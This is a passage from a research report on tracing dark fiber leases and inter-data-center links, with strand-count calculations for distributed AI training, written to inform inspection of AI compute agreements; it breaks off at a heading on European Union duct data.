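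The available evidence of the databases' accuracy is indirect. The InterTubes map looked much like the commercial ones, but both may rely on the same public maps from carriers. The Navy renewed its subscription to GeoTel's data, which suggests that the data has some use. According to HigherGov, the Marine Corps concluded that no other company could meet its requirement, but this was a judgment about the products on sale, not a measurement of accuracy. The testimonials on GeoTel's website come from customers and business partners.

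A researcher could run a basic test of the databases without much difficulty. The first step would be to choose a few dozen cables with well-documented routes, such as those that carriers built with public grants, and count how many each database includes. The researcher could then pick a sample of lines from each database and ask the carriers whether those cables exist and who owns them. Utah's open map would also help check coverage of publicly owned fiber, which the vendors seem most likely to miss.

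Coverage of private cables would be the hardest to test, because the researcher would need to know where some of them are. A government could ask a few cloud companies for their routes in confidence and compare them with the commercial maps. The FCC's maps would have been a good benchmark for ordinary carriers in 2015 if its confidentiality rules had allowed the comparison.

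## What public documents reveal about dark fiber leases, 2019 to 2026

Route databases seldom show who uses the strands in a cable. That information is in the contracts, most of which are private. Parts of them become public through company accounts, sales announcements, grant reports and court cases.

### The clauses of an IRU

Some cities publish their own IRUs, and courts describe others in their rulings. Compute Law Blog's *Dark fiber and long-term fiber agreements for AI data centers*, by law student Junde Liu, draws on both kinds of document, including a City of Decatur IRU and a 2006 ruling from the bankruptcy of the carrier WorldCom. The table lists terms that Liu describes as usual or advisable.

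| Clause | Terms | What an inspector could learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strands and route | A defined number of fibers along a specified route, for the holder's exclusive use | The strand count and the endpoints |
| Term | 20 to 30 years, often with options to renew | How long the right lasts |
| Payment | A lump sum, often half at signing and half after the fiber passes testing | When the strands were ready to use |
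| Maintenance | Repair crews available at all hours, with set response times | Who looks after the cable |
| Equipment | The holder installs its own, sometimes including equipment along the route | Which amplifier sites to visit |
| Transfer | The holder may assign its fibers to another company | Whether the original holder may have passed them on |
| Lost right of way | The carrier provides another route or a refund | Whether the strands could move |

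Liu's list doesn't include a confidentiality clause, but large commercial deals usually have one. Such a clause may be why Zayo's product chief couldn't name the customer for a "monster deal" when he or she spoke in April 2026. Four months later, the company announced that the customer was Nvidia.

The wording of an IRU matters most if the carrier goes bankrupt. A bankrupt company can reject contracts that both sides still have to perform, which would leave the customer with only a claim for damages. In the WorldCom case, the contract gave exclusive rights to specific fibers, called the deal a sale and purchase, and required full payment up front. The court ruled that the customer held a property right in the fibers, and that right survived the bankruptcy. Buyers so have good reason to insist that contracts identify their strands precisely.

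Carriers mostly price IRUs per fiber mile, but they rarely publish the price. Zayo may have revealed one by accident in its June 2026 report on the grant-funded route from Oregon to Nevada. The report describes a contribution of 429 miles of fiber to the project through an in-kind IRU, and it lists $3,088,800 of Zayo's own money or assets under "miscellaneous". It also gives 12 as the number of strands deployed in the period when those 429 miles first appeared. The numbers fit together exactly:

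12 strands × 429 miles × $600 = $3,088,800

Zayo doesn't explain the figure, so the $600 is an inference. It's also Zayo's valuation of its own contribution, and a customer might pay more or less. The form lists the 429 miles as "leased", so that label apparently doesn't mean that Zayo rents them from another carrier.

### What the accounts show

New American lease accounting rules, which took effect for public companies in 2019, require a company to first decide whether a fiber contract contains a lease. Cable One's *Leases*, a note to the company's 2025 accounts, gives a three-part test: the fiber must be specifically identifiable, the customer must get substantially all the economic benefit from it, and the customer must have the right to direct its use. Dark strands usually meet this test, but lit capacity often doesn't, because the carrier can move the customer's traffic from one strand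 to another.

The seller then classifies the lease. Suppose a customer prepays $20 million for a 20-year IRU. If the cable has 25 years of useful life left, the IRU covers most of it, so the seller treats the deal as a sale (a "sales-type lease") and books the $20 million when the customer receives the strands. If the cable is new and should last 40 years, the seller will probably treat the deal as an operating lease and book $1 million a year. A seller can still book everything at once, as Qwest did, but only for leases that pass tests like this one.

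The buyer records the right to use the strands as an asset and what it still owes as a liability, though it can leave leases of 12 months or less off the balance sheet. Liu describes a shorter dark fiber lease as an operating expense. That is right for the yearly cost, but a five-year lease now also appears on the buyer's balance sheet.

A fully prepaid IRU creates no liability, because the buyer has nothing left to pay. It therefore doesn't appear in companies' published tables of future payments, even if it runs for another 19 years.

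#### Uniti and Lumen

*Leases*, in Uniti's 2025 accounts, gives a separate figure for dark fiber IRUs that the company treats as sales. They brought in $16.3 million in 2025, up from $7.8 million in 2024 and $0.9 million in 2023. At $600 per fiber mile, $16.3 million would buy 200 strands over about 136 miles, so Uniti is unlikely to have sold several 200-strand cross-country paths this way in 2025. It could still have provided them under operating leases.

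Uniti's income from operating leases was much larger, at $669.4 million, but had fallen from $921.4 million in 2024, mainly because of a merger. Uniti had leased network assets to Windstream, another carrier, and when the two combined in August 2025, these leases became internal transactions and dropped out of the accounts. Uniti listed $4.3 billion of fiber among the assets it leased to others for 2024, but none for 2025, because the remaining amount was too small to matter. If an AI company bought a carrier that leased it fiber, those leases could drop out of the accounts in the same way.

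Uniti expects to receive $860.8 million under its remaining operating leases, including $456.1 million after 2030. The leases run from less than a year to 35 years. A reader can't tell how many customers will pay this money, how much of it is for fiber, or where any of the fiber runs.

Lumen, which has a network of roughly 350,000 route miles, publishes less. Its *Note 5 — Leases* reports $1.1 billion of operating lease revenue in 2025, or 9% of the company's total. That figure combines dark fiber and conduit with offices, equipment, and space in data centers and switching sites. The note includes a schedule of the payments Lumen owes but not of the payments it expects to receive. *Note 4 — Revenue Recognition* also groups dark fiber with other products, in a category called "Grow" that includes cloud services and managed security.

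#### Swaps under the current rules

American accounting rules now generally don't let two companies in the same business count a swap as revenue if they make it to help serve their own customers. If a non-cash exchange barely changes a company's expected future cash flows, the company keeps the asset at its old book value and records no gain. Companies can still record other exchanges at market value.

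These rules make it harder to repeat what Qwest did, but they can also make swaps harder to see. Qwest's swaps greatly increased its reported revenue. Two carriers that exchange similar strands today and follow the rules may have no revenue, cash or gain to report. Neither Uniti nor Lumen has a line for swaps in its lease note, so an investor can't tell whether either company made any.

### Lumen's Private Connectivity Fabric

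Lumen sells custom networks to large technology companies under the name Private Connectivity Fabric (PCF). A PCF contract can include strands in existing cables, new fiber on old or new routes, and software for managing the connections, so its value can't be converted into a number of strands.

Microsoft was the first big customer Lumen announced, in 2024. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Lumen deploys 400G on a routed optical network*, which reproduces several announcements, Lumen's marketing chief said the network would use new and existing American routes. Microsoft would control its speeds, routes and backup options through Lumen's software, he said, so it could change routes without a new contract. He declined to give the speeds or the number of data centers.

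In August 2024, Lumen announced new deals totaling $5 billion and said customers were discussing another $7 billion (*AI Demand Drives $5 Billion in New Business*, 2024). Lumen (2024) told investors in a filing it expected to receive most of the cash over three to four years. The market research company IDC later named Microsoft, Meta, Amazon's cloud business and Google in the title of a PCF report hosted on Lumen's website. The public therefore knew four of the customers and the total value, but not how much each one had bought.

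A much smaller customer, Prometheus Hyperscale, was more open and named the sites Lumen would connect: a flagship data center in Evanston, Wyoming, and future ones in Pueblo, Fort Morgan, Phoenix and Tucson. A young company looking for tenants and investors benefits more than Microsoft does from announcing a good network connection.

Lumen signed another $1 billion of PCF deals in October 2025, bringing the total above $10 billion. Its finance chief, Chris Stansbury, told Reuters that most of this came from one client, which he didn't name. Neoclouds, newer companies that rent out AI computing power, had also become buyers, according to Fierce Network's *Lumen says neoclouds now fuel its enterprise growth*.

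Lumen reported an additional $2.5 billion with its results for the last quarter of 2025. *Lumen CEO* (Narcisi, 2026) reported that the total was over $13.5 billion by November 2026, including $700 million from the third quarter.

Very little of this money has appeared as revenue. According to MarketBeat's summary of an investor call, PCF revenue was $116 million for 2025, around 1% of the value of the contracts signed by then. Lumen collects about 90% of the cash in advance but books revenue only when the fiber is lit. An inspector who watched revenue would learn of a large deal years after it was signed, so sales announcements are a better early warning, even without customers' names.

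### Zayo's long-haul projects

In April 2026, Zayo announced that it was building 8,000 route miles for an unnamed "leading global AI infrastructure partner" and other customers. About 3,000 miles were on new routes and the rest were overbuilds, which add fiber along routes Zayo already has. The company listed every route by its end cities, such as Denver to Chicago and Las Vegas to Phoenix.

The announcement gave no strand counts, but it did give a total of more than 15 million fiber miles, from which a reader can work out an average:

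15,000,000 ÷ 8,000 = 1,875 strands

That is about 14 times the average across Zayo's whole network at the time. Individual routes could be well above or below that average, which includes strands for every customer.

The list of routes has also changed. In the version on its website, Zayo lists Omaha to Chicago instead of Kansas City to Omaha and adds an overbuild from Cleveland to Columbus. The total is 8,000 miles in both versions, and Zayo doesn't note the change in either version. The website's version is probably newer, because its ten overbuilds match what Zayo said in August. Anyone relying on these announcements should save a copy of each version.

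On August 6, Zayo named Nvidia as the customer. In Fierce Network's *Zayo confirms Nvidia as its new 'monster' customer*, the company's chief executive said that the "popular routes" would get at least 1,728 fibers and that Nvidia was leasing fiber on eight other Zayo routes that already had enough capacity. Zayo didn't list those eight routes, which may be the most important omission for an inspector, because a lease on an existing cable requires little or no digging and may leave no permits to find.

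*Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic* (Casper, 2026) reports, citing a spokesperson, that Nvidia is a customer of the network and not an investor in it. Zayo will own the cables and sell the remaining capacity to others. Nvidia's share of the strands isn't public. Even if it were, it might not show who uses the fiber, because Nvidia supplies chips to many AI companies and could let some of them use its strands.

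Zayo wouldn't tell Fierce Network what the project cost or how much Nvidia was paying. In April it had said only that the cost was "in the billions", according to Fierce Network's *Zayo’s long-haul business is going gangbusters because of AI*. Zayo was also installing enough conduit on the new builds for about 20,000 strands, most of which it would add later. The number of strands on these routes could therefore grow roughly tenfold without another announcement.

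Zayo expects to finish the first routes in 2027 and all of them by 2030. By September 2026, it had expanded its plans to 15,000 new route miles by 2030, including the 8,000 with Nvidia, according to *Zayo locks in fiber supply as AI infrastructure demand intensifies* (Tomás, 2026).

Lumen has been less willing to build new long-haul routes. Stansbury told Fierce Network that "the economics stink", but Lumen is building the NorthLine route between Seattle and Minneapolis with a partner it declined to name.

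### Comparing the disclosures

The table shows what became public about each deal. The last two rows cover a grant-funded route and an anonymous sale. Compute Law Blog quotes the figures for the sale from the technology writer Om Malik.

| Deal | Customer | Route | Strand count | Value | Who disclosed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lumen and Microsoft, 2024 | Named | Not given | Not given | Not given | Both companies |
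| Lumen and Prometheus, 2024 | Named | Five sites, but not the paths between them | Not given | Not given | Both companies |
| Lumen's deals of October 2025 | Mostly one unnamed client | Not given | Not given | $1 billion in total | Lumen |
| Lumen's deals of the third quarter of 2026 | Not given | Not given | Not given | $700 million in total | Lumen |
| Zayo and Nvidia, as of April 2026 | Withheld | End cities of 15 or 16 routes | Only as total fiber miles | Construction cost "in the billions" | Zayo |
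| Zayo and Nvidia, as of August 2026 | Named | 16 routes, plus 8 unlisted | At least 1,728 on popular routes, but not Nvidia's share | Refused | Both companies |
| Zayo's grant-funded route | Five unnamed internet providers or wholesalers | Umatilla to Reno | 432 on the new section | $42.2 million project budget | Zayo, in a federal report |
| Largest long-haul dark fiber sale of 2024 | "A single hyperscaler" | Not given | 864 | Not given | Om Malik |

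No row has all four details. Lumen, a public company, tends to reveal the value and withhold the route, while Zayo, which is privately held, does the opposite. Lumen's shareholders want to know how much it has sold. Zayo wants other customers to buy the spare strands on its new routes, so it has to tell them where those routes are.

The only strand count for a single customer's purchase is the 864 in the last row, which doesn't include the customer's name or the location. An inspector with other evidence might be able to match such a sale to a site, but the strand count alone doesn't help much.

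### Where public records show more

Federal grants produce the most detailed records of a route. Zayo has won more than $300 million in federal and state grants, according to *Testimony of Michael McKerley* (2026), and files reports on the federal ones twice a year. When Zayo announced the Oregon to Nevada route, Converge Digest reported only a "high fiber count", but the grant report gives the exact count, the cost per mile and the design depth. TelecomDrive's *Zayo Levels Up Its AI-Ready Infrastructure with New Routes* gives the length of a route from Chicago to Minneapolis, 521 miles, but describes its strand count only as "ultra-high".

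Grant reports also have gaps. Zayo reports five agreements with internet providers and wholesalers but doesn't name the companies or say who will use the rest of the 432 strands. It sent a digital map of the route to the federal agency that runs the program, but the published report contains only the file's name.

Some details are also out of date. The June 2026 report lists Zayo's network at 133,000 route miles, the same figure Zayo (2025) used in a report on another grant. But Zayo's announcements put the network at 148,000 route miles by April 2026, and at 224,000 route miles and 32 million fiber miles after it bought Crown Castle's fiber business.

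Contracts with public bodies can reveal who uses whose cables. According to a document on the Kentucky legislature's website, McKerley, who runs Zayo's public-sector business, told legislators in June 2026 that Zayo connects every public school district in the state partly over its own network, partly over the KentuckyWired network through a company called Accelecom, and partly over other companies' fiber. However, school districts are the kind of customer an inspector cares about least.

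Electric utilities leave useful records in some states. Liu notes that California's investor-owned utilities need the state commission's approval before they lease out fiber. These approvals could reveal utility fiber that commercial route databases miss, although a utility may ask the commission to keep parts of its application confidential.

Bankruptcies expose contracts because customers have to defend their rights in court, as happened with WorldCom. Some buyers may appear in public records before any bankruptcy. Liu advises buyers to have the carrier file a financing statement, a public notice that records one company's claim on another's property. State offices keep these notices, and anyone can search them by the carrier's name. An inspector should search them, since one could connect an AI company to a carrier while both are still solvent. It's unclear how many fiber buyers follow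 Liu's advice, and a notice can describe the fiber very generally.

Merger documents mostly give totals. Zayo's announcements about Crown Castle list 90,000 metro route miles and 40,000 connected business locations but don't describe individual leases. The companies' advisers would normally have reviewed the important contracts privately.

Public companies also have to file with the SEC any contracts that are important to their business, though most ordinary sales are exempt. Since 2019 they have been able to redact certain terms without asking the SEC first. Even a heavily redacted fiber contract could be valuable if it named the customer and the cities at each end of the route. But when Lumen told investors about its first $5 billion of PCF sales, its filing attached a press release rather than the contracts.

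### Where public records show less

Zayo is privately held, so it doesn't have to publish accounts like Uniti's or Lumen's. But it sold investors $2.37 billion of notes backed by fiber and the associated customer contracts, bringing its total from such sales to more than $6 billion (Zayo, 2026). It used exemptions for private offerings, so it didn't have to register the notes with the SEC. The buyers needed to know what they were lending against, so they and their advisers probably saw a good deal of information about the contracts. A government with the power to demand documents might be able to get that information from them.

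There is also no public price list for dark fiber. Common carriers (companies that must serve all customers on equal terms) have to file their rates with the FCC, but most dark fiber providers avoid that status. According to Liu, the FCC once issued orders that would have made the large local telephone companies file rates for dark fiber. It vacated the orders in 2008 without deciding how the law treats dark fiber in general.

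Disclosure also depends on size, because companies can leave out information that isn't material, meaning it wouldn't affect an investor's decision. Cable One leases fiber to others for up to ten years but gives no figures for this business because it considers them immaterial.

The problem is worse on the buyer's side, because fiber deals are so small relative to the largest AI companies' spending. At $600 per fiber mile, 200 strands over 500 miles would cost $60 million. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent $130.65 billion on capital projects in the first quarter of 2026, or about $33 billion each on average. The fiber would be about 0.2% of that quarterly average, too little for investors to notice.

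### The case for confidentiality

Carriers have three main reasons to keep these contracts private: prices, customers' plans and security.

The argument about prices is the strongest. When Casper asked about the terms of the Nvidia deal, Zayo would say only that it followed the company's standard framework. Large buyers negotiate separately, and one that knew Nvidia's price would use it to ask for a discount. Zayo did publish construction costs and, apparently, a price per fiber mile in its grant report, without obvious harm to its business. But a buyer of hundreds of strands would learn very little from a price for 12 strands through rural Oregon, and nobody outside Zayo would know if publishing it had weakened the company's position in a negotiation.

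Zayo's disclosures about its new routes suggest that, in some deals, customers' plans need to stay secret for months rather than for the 20 years of an IRU. Zayo chose the routes by studying where electricity was available and where it expected data centers to follow. A competitor who learned this early could buy land or power there first. Yet Zayo published the end cities in April 2026 and Nvidia's name in August, years before most of the routes will be ready. The companies chose those dates themselves, so the example doesn't show that forced disclosure would be harmless.

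The security argument applies mostly to exact routes, as it did with Sean Gorman's maps, and less to customers' names. Zayo's public grant report already describes how deep the fiber is and how the amplifier huts are built and powered. Knowing that Nvidia uses some of the strands would help an attacker choose a target, but Zayo has announced that too.

An inspector wouldn't need the price, which is the detail carriers have the best reason to protect. In a confidential collection like the FCC's, carriers could report the holder, endpoints and strand count of each large lease and be allowed to leave out the payment terms. The grant program already divides information similarly, giving the map to the agency and the totals to the public.

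## Dedicated fiber between AI sites, 2024 to 2026

Companies have bought a lot of fiber for AI since 2024, and some now run data centers in different places as one cluster. But training itself can need far fewer strands than one might expect from Zayo's 1,728-strand cables and Lumen's $13.5 billion of sales. By the arithmetic below, two sites could train a model with 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) over eight strands.

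### Microsoft's AI network

Microsoft has built data centers to a design called Fairwater in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and near Atlanta. The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025, and Microsoft (2026) announced in June that the first Wisconsin facility was fully operational. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025), in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, estimate that the main building at each site holds more than 150,000 Nvidia chips. An agreement that capped each site at 200,000 chips would permit both buildings, although together they hold more than 300,000.

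Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites are roughly 1,000 km (620 miles) apart, according to ETCentric's *Microsoft Introduces New Era of Connected AI Super Clusters*. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Microsoft says it built them so far apart because of where land and power were available. It connected them with a dedicated network, the AI WAN (wide area network), so that they can work on the same training run, and it plans to add other sites around the country.

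Microsoft deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber for this network, which increased its overall mileage by more than 25% in one year. It built some of the cables and repurposed others it had acquired years earlier. Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, a post about the same launch, describes all 120,000 as "new fiber miles across the US". Both accounts could be right if "new" means new to Microsoft's AI network. Microsoft doesn't say how much of the fiber is old. This would matter to anyone tracing the network, because a company can repurpose strands without digging.

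The figure must refer to fiber miles. A network of 120,000 route miles would be about four-fifths the size of Zayo's entire network in April 2026. To convert it to route miles, divide by the average number of strands that Microsoft holds on each route:

| Microsoft's strands per route, on average | Length of the network in route miles |
| --- | --- |
| 12 | 10,000 |
| 24 | 5,000 |
| 48 | 2,500 |
| 144 | 833 |
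| 432 | 278 |
| 864 | 139 |

The last two rows are impossible if the network reaches from Wisconsin to Atlanta. At 144 strands, that one link would use up nearly all the fiber, since a cable that ran 20% farther than the straight line, as the typical InterTubes conduit does, would be about 745 miles long. Microsoft describes a network that spans the continent, so its average is probably a few dozen strands or fewer. Some links could have many more than the average. Microsoft's cables may also contain other companies' strands, especially where it uses a carrier's fiber. (Lumen's 2024 deal with Microsoft may have supplied some of it, but neither company has said so.)

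The network's estimated capacity also suggests a fairly small number of fibers. Eliahou Ontiveros and his colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, report that Microsoft planned to connect its main AI regions at more than 300 terabits per second (Tbit/s), with room to grow beyond 10,000. Epoch AI assumes that each fiber pair carries 51.2 Tbit/s. At that rate, 300 Tbit/s would take six pairs, or 12 strands, and 10,000 Tbit/s would take 392 strands. It isn't clear whether these capacities apply to each link or to the whole network.

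### Other linked sites

Google was connecting nearby sites before Microsoft announced its network. In *Multi-Datacenter Training*, Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024) describe three Google sites about 15 miles apart around Council Bluffs and Omaha, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska. They expected the four to form a one-gigawatt cluster by 2026. Google had already trained one of its first Gemini models across several data centers. Links of these lengths may need no amplifier sites.

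The newest commercial example is about as short. WhiteFiber, which rents out AI computing power, joined two data centers 83 km (52 miles) apart into one logical cluster, according to DriveNets' *Scale-across AI*. DriveNets supplied the networking technology and calls the result the first commercial AI supercluster of its kind, as Telecompaper's *DriveNets partners WhiteFiber to deploy logical AI supercluster* reports. Whether it was first depends on the definition, because Microsoft had announced its much longer connection in 2025. WhiteFiber is far smaller than Microsoft or Google, so an inspector could no longer assume that only the largest companies link their sites this way.

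Internet2, which runs a national network for American universities and research institutions, has published the most useful measurement. It is building a separate network for AI research with an industry member it doesn't name. James Deaton, a vice president of Internet2, reports that the first phase connected two data centers 300 km apart at 57.6 Tbit/s over a single fiber pair. The next phase adds three sites and 80.8 Tbit/s. The finished network will cover more than 3,400 km and have a total capacity of just over 138 Tbit/s, spread over several links, so the capacity between any two sites may be lower.

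If every Internet2 link used one pair of strands, the whole network would need about 4,200 fiber miles, or 3.5% of Microsoft's figure. The real total may be higher, because Deaton gives a strand count only for the first link. That link still shows that two strands can carry a great deal of AI traffic over a distance that would take an inspector several hours to drive.

In a test over a longer distance in May 2025, Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI. That is about as far as from Mount Pleasant to Atlanta. Nvidia now sells networking equipment designed for clusters spread over hundreds of kilometers.

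### Calculating the number of strands

How much fiber training needs depends on how the sites divide the work. In the simplest method, data parallelism, each site has a full copy of the model and processes its share of a batch of training data. It then calculates a gradient, a list of small corrections with one number for each parameter. The sites exchange and combine their gradients, then all make the same correction before starting the next batch.

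Each site therefore sends about as many numbers as the model has parameters, however large the batch is. While it waits for the exchange to finish, its chips may be idle. The number of fiber pairs follows from how much data the sites exchange and how long they are willing to wait:

pairs = (parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ (seconds allowed for transfer × bits per second on one pair)

Both sites can send their gradients at once, and the number of strands is twice the number of pairs.

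#### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt case

Epoch AI applied this reasoning to a hypothetical training run using about 100 times as much computing power as the one for Grok 4, which Epoch AI considered the largest at the time. The run would be spread across 23 data centers in the eastern half of the United States, built beside gas power plants with spare capacity and connected by a 4,800 km ring of fiber. Together, the data centers would draw 10 gigawatts and run about 3.7 million Nvidia chips.

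The calculation has five steps:

1. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and each number in the gradient takes 16 bits. The sites must therefore send 72 trillion × 16 = 1,152 trillion bits, or 1,152 terabits, along each link.
2. The model trains on 2,000 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in batches of 1.1 billion, which makes about 1.8 million batches. To finish in 100 days, the sites have to process one every 4.8 seconds.
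3. Epoch AI lets communication add at most 5% to the training time, or about a quarter of a second per batch. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km through fiber. Epoch AI allots about 0.19 seconds to the transfer itself, which leaves a small margin.
4. Sending 1,152 terabits in 0.19 seconds takes about 6,000 Tbit/s, or 6 petabits per second.
5. One fiber pair carries 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s each, or 51.2 Tbit/s. Dividing 6,000 by 51.2 gives 117 pairs, which Epoch AI rounds to about 120.

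The result is about 240 strands on each link. In a ring of 23 sites, the exact amount of data on each link is 22/23 of the model's size, which makes little difference to the strand count.

The batch size is probably the least certain number. Larger batches give more precise corrections, but beyond a certain size the improvement is very small. Epoch AI extrapolated from published research to estimate that size at about 17 times the largest batch DeepSeek used for its V3 model. If the true size were half that estimate, the sites would have half as long to process each batch and would need about twice as many strands to stay within the 5% limit.

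#### A two-site illustration

A smaller, hypothetical example is closer to what two declared sites might do today. Suppose they train a model with 2 trillion parameters, the size of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew. Each gradient number again takes 16 bits, and the sites allow 0.2 seconds for each transfer.

2 trillion × 16 bits = 32 terabits

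32 terabits ÷ 0.2 seconds = 160 Tbit/s

160 ÷ 51.2 = 3.1, so the sites need four pairs, or eight strands

Allowing only 0.2 seconds for the transfer is strict for a model of this size. Meta trained Behemoth on more than 30 trillion tokens. If the useful batch size grows with the square root of the amount of data, as Epoch AI assumes, the largest useful batch would be about 135 million tokens. A 100-day run would then process a batch every 39 seconds, and accepting a 5% delay would leave almost 2 seconds for the transfer. The link would need only 17 Tbit/s, a third of the capacity of one fiber pair. Two sites would need all eight strands only if they had enough chips to finish training in about ten days.

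Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter test model would need only one fiber pair even with a 0.2-second limit, because it needs just 27 Tbit/s. Microsoft says it designed the Fairwater network to support models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. A model with 200 trillion parameters would need 313 pairs, or 626 strands, under the same limit.

### How distance and equipment change the result

The capacity of a fiber pair varies. Patel and colleagues put typical deployments at 20 to 60 Tbit/s and calculate a maximum of 121.6 Tbit/s for a system with 152 channels of 800 Gbit/s each.

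Distance is one reason for the wide range. Transmission equipment encodes data by varying the strength, phase and polarization of light. Each signal carries 8 bits if the equipment can produce 256 distinct signals, and 12 bits if it can produce 4,096. The receiver has to tell these signals apart, which gets harder with distance because every amplifier adds a little noise. Zayo's 622-mile route from Umatilla to Reno, about as long as the distance between Microsoft's two sites, has 13 amplifier sites, according to Data Center Frontier. On a route like this, an operator may have to use fewer distinct signals and accept a lower capacity.

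An operator can also regenerate the signal partway by converting it to electronic form, cleaning it up and sending it again. This preserves the capacity but requires another set of expensive equipment for each channel. Patel and colleagues say some routes of thousands of kilometers need regeneration.

Epoch AI's assumption of 51.2 Tbit/s looks reasonable for its own example, where neighboring sites are about 210 km apart on average, because Internet2 achieved slightly more over 300 km. It may be too high for 1,000 km. Internet2's remaining links cover about 3,100 km and add only 80.8 Tbit/s. If there are three, they average about 1,000 km and 27 Tbit/s each. This is weak evidence about the effect of distance, since Internet2's partner may have wanted less capacity on those links.

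Very short links can have a low capacity per pair for a different reason. Patel and colleagues say that large cloud companies typically lay thousands of pairs between sites less than about 50 km apart. They can then give each 400 Gbit/s transceiver (the device that sends and receives the light) its own pair, so they don't need equipment to combine many channels. This uses less than 1% of what a pair can carry, but it saves space in the data center. The table shows how these choices affect the two examples.

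| Capacity of one pair | Where the figure comes from | Strands for the two-site illustration | Strands for Epoch AI's case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 Tbit/s | One transceiver per pair on a short link | 800 | 30,000 |
| 20 Tbit/s | Low end of typical deployments in 2024 | 16 | 600 |
| 51.2 Tbit/s | Epoch AI's assumption | 8 | About 240 |
| 57.6 Tbit/s | Internet2 over 300 km | 6 | 210 |
| 121.6 Tbit/s | Theoretical maximum given in 2024 | 4 | 100 |

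The same training run could therefore use 4 strands or 800, depending mostly on the equipment at each end. An inspector might count 800 strands between two buildings 20 miles apart on a link with no more capacity than an eight-strand link elsewhere.

### Trading time for fiber

The time allowed for each transfer is also a choice. Epoch AI's 5% limit makes sense for a company that wants to keep its chips in use. In Epoch AI's example, the racks of chips cost about $150 billion and the whole network about $410 million, so it would be foolish to leave the chips idle to save on fiber.

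A company could use fewer fiber strands by training more slowly. If the 72-trillion-parameter run took 200 days instead of 100, each transfer could last almost 4.8 seconds, and the link would need about 240 Tbit/s, or five fiber pairs instead of 120. The world's most expensive computers would then sit idle for a total of 100 days, which no company would normally accept. But someone evading a per-site cap might accept some delay if a small link were much easier to hide.

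Patel and colleagues also expected companies to accept longer waits for transfers between distant regions. For a model with 100 trillion parameters of 32 bits each, they thought 1,000 Tbit/s was a reasonable capacity, at which a transfer takes 3.2 seconds. The link would need only 20 fiber pairs, a sixth of Epoch AI's number, even though the model is larger and uses twice as many bits per parameter. They assumed that the sites would exchange data only every few training steps, so a longer wait would do less harm.

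Epoch AI's method is also cautious in assuming that the chips are idle during a transfer, because sites can start sending the corrections for one part of the model while they are still calculating the rest. Low-communication training methods, such as the one in Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), reduce the need for fiber further.

### What a high strand count indicates

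Eight strands are less than 2% of a 432-strand cable like the one Zayo built in California, and less than 0.5% of a 1,728-strand cable. They would also fit in an average Uniti route, which has 47 strands. On most routes, a carrier could supply a link for present-day training from its spare strands. Epoch AI's far larger training run would take about 14% of a 1,728-strand cable.

Training across two sites therefore doesn't require high-count paths. A company that holds hundreds of strands between two places may be planning for models far larger than today's, or it may be using simple equipment on a short link, as in the first row of the table above. The most common explanation is probably spare capacity. Patel and colleagues estimate that laying 1,000 pairs between Phoenix and Dallas would cost only slightly more than laying 200.

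Using those strands is much more expensive than owning them. Each channel needs a device called a transponder at each end to put its signal on the long-haul line. Epoch AI's network would have about 7,500 channels on each of its 23 links, so it would need about 345,000 transponders. Epoch AI's cost assumptions cover fiber and switches but not transponders. At an assumed $10,000 each, they would add about $3.5 billion. That is about 4% of the cost of building the data centers, but more than eight times Epoch AI's estimate for the whole network. Companies therefore have good reason to buy many strands at once and light them as their needs grow.

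For the same reason, a company's lit capacity is better evidence of what it is doing now than the number of strands it holds, which mostly indicates how much it could do later.

### Ordinary uses of large links

Data centers also exchange large amounts of data for reasons unrelated to joint training:

- **Backup and storage.** Companies keep copies of data in several places in case one site fails. They also move training data to wherever they have free chips.
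- **Serving users.** Answers have to travel from the data center to customers, often through a hub in another city. A site built in a remote area for its cheap power may depend on long-haul fiber for all of this traffic.
- **Sharing out work.** Microsoft uses its AI network to assign different jobs to different sites and keep more of its chips busy. These jobs include fine-tuning models, generating artificial training data and running Copilot, its AI assistant.
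- **Reliability.** A second route keeps a site connected when someone cuts the first. It doubles the strands without adding to the everyday traffic.
- **Resale.** Carriers and smaller cloud companies buy capacity for customers they haven't signed yet.

These uses are common on the routes an inspector would examine. Data Center Frontier reports that demand for Zayo's long-haul dark fiber doubled in 2025, and that carriers and the largest cloud companies made 95% of its long-haul fiber purchases. Two big sites with the same owner will often have a substantial link between them even if no model is ever trained across both.

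Some of these uses need about as much capacity as training does. The table compares them using round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Use | Assumption | Capacity needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text answers | 10 million people at once, each receiving 1 kilobyte per second | 0.08 Tbit/s |
| Copying a finished model | 2 trillion parameters at 16 bits, sent in one minute | 0.5 Tbit/s |
| Training, relaxed | 2 trillion parameters, 1.9 seconds per transfer | 17 Tbit/s |
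| Copying stored data | One exabyte (a billion gigabytes) in two days | 46 Tbit/s |
| Video | 10 million people at once, each receiving 5 megabits per second | 50 Tbit/s |
| Training, strict | 2 trillion parameters, 0.2 seconds per transfer | 160 Tbit/s |

Text needs very little capacity. Video and large storage copies each need about one fiber pair, which is more than the relaxed version of training needs and about a third of what the strict version needs. Microsoft says its network connects exabytes of storage, so the copying example is plausible for a company of that size. A smaller company would have trouble justifying the same capacity.

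The overlap creates a problem for the test of an "unexplained" path. In the earlier example, two declared sites sent each other nightly backups, so one fiber pair between them counted as explained. That pair could also carry synchronized training for Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model, or for a 2-trillion-parameter model at the relaxed speed. The owner could run the backups for an hour each night and train for the other 23 hours without adding a strand.

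## Route data outside the United States

An agreement on AI sites would need route data from every country with declared sites, but most of the databases, court files and company accounts described so far are American. Other governments collect different information and restrict it differently. The European Union requires telecom companies and utilities to report where their ducts run, and China controls who may make maps.

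### Ducts and poles in the European Union

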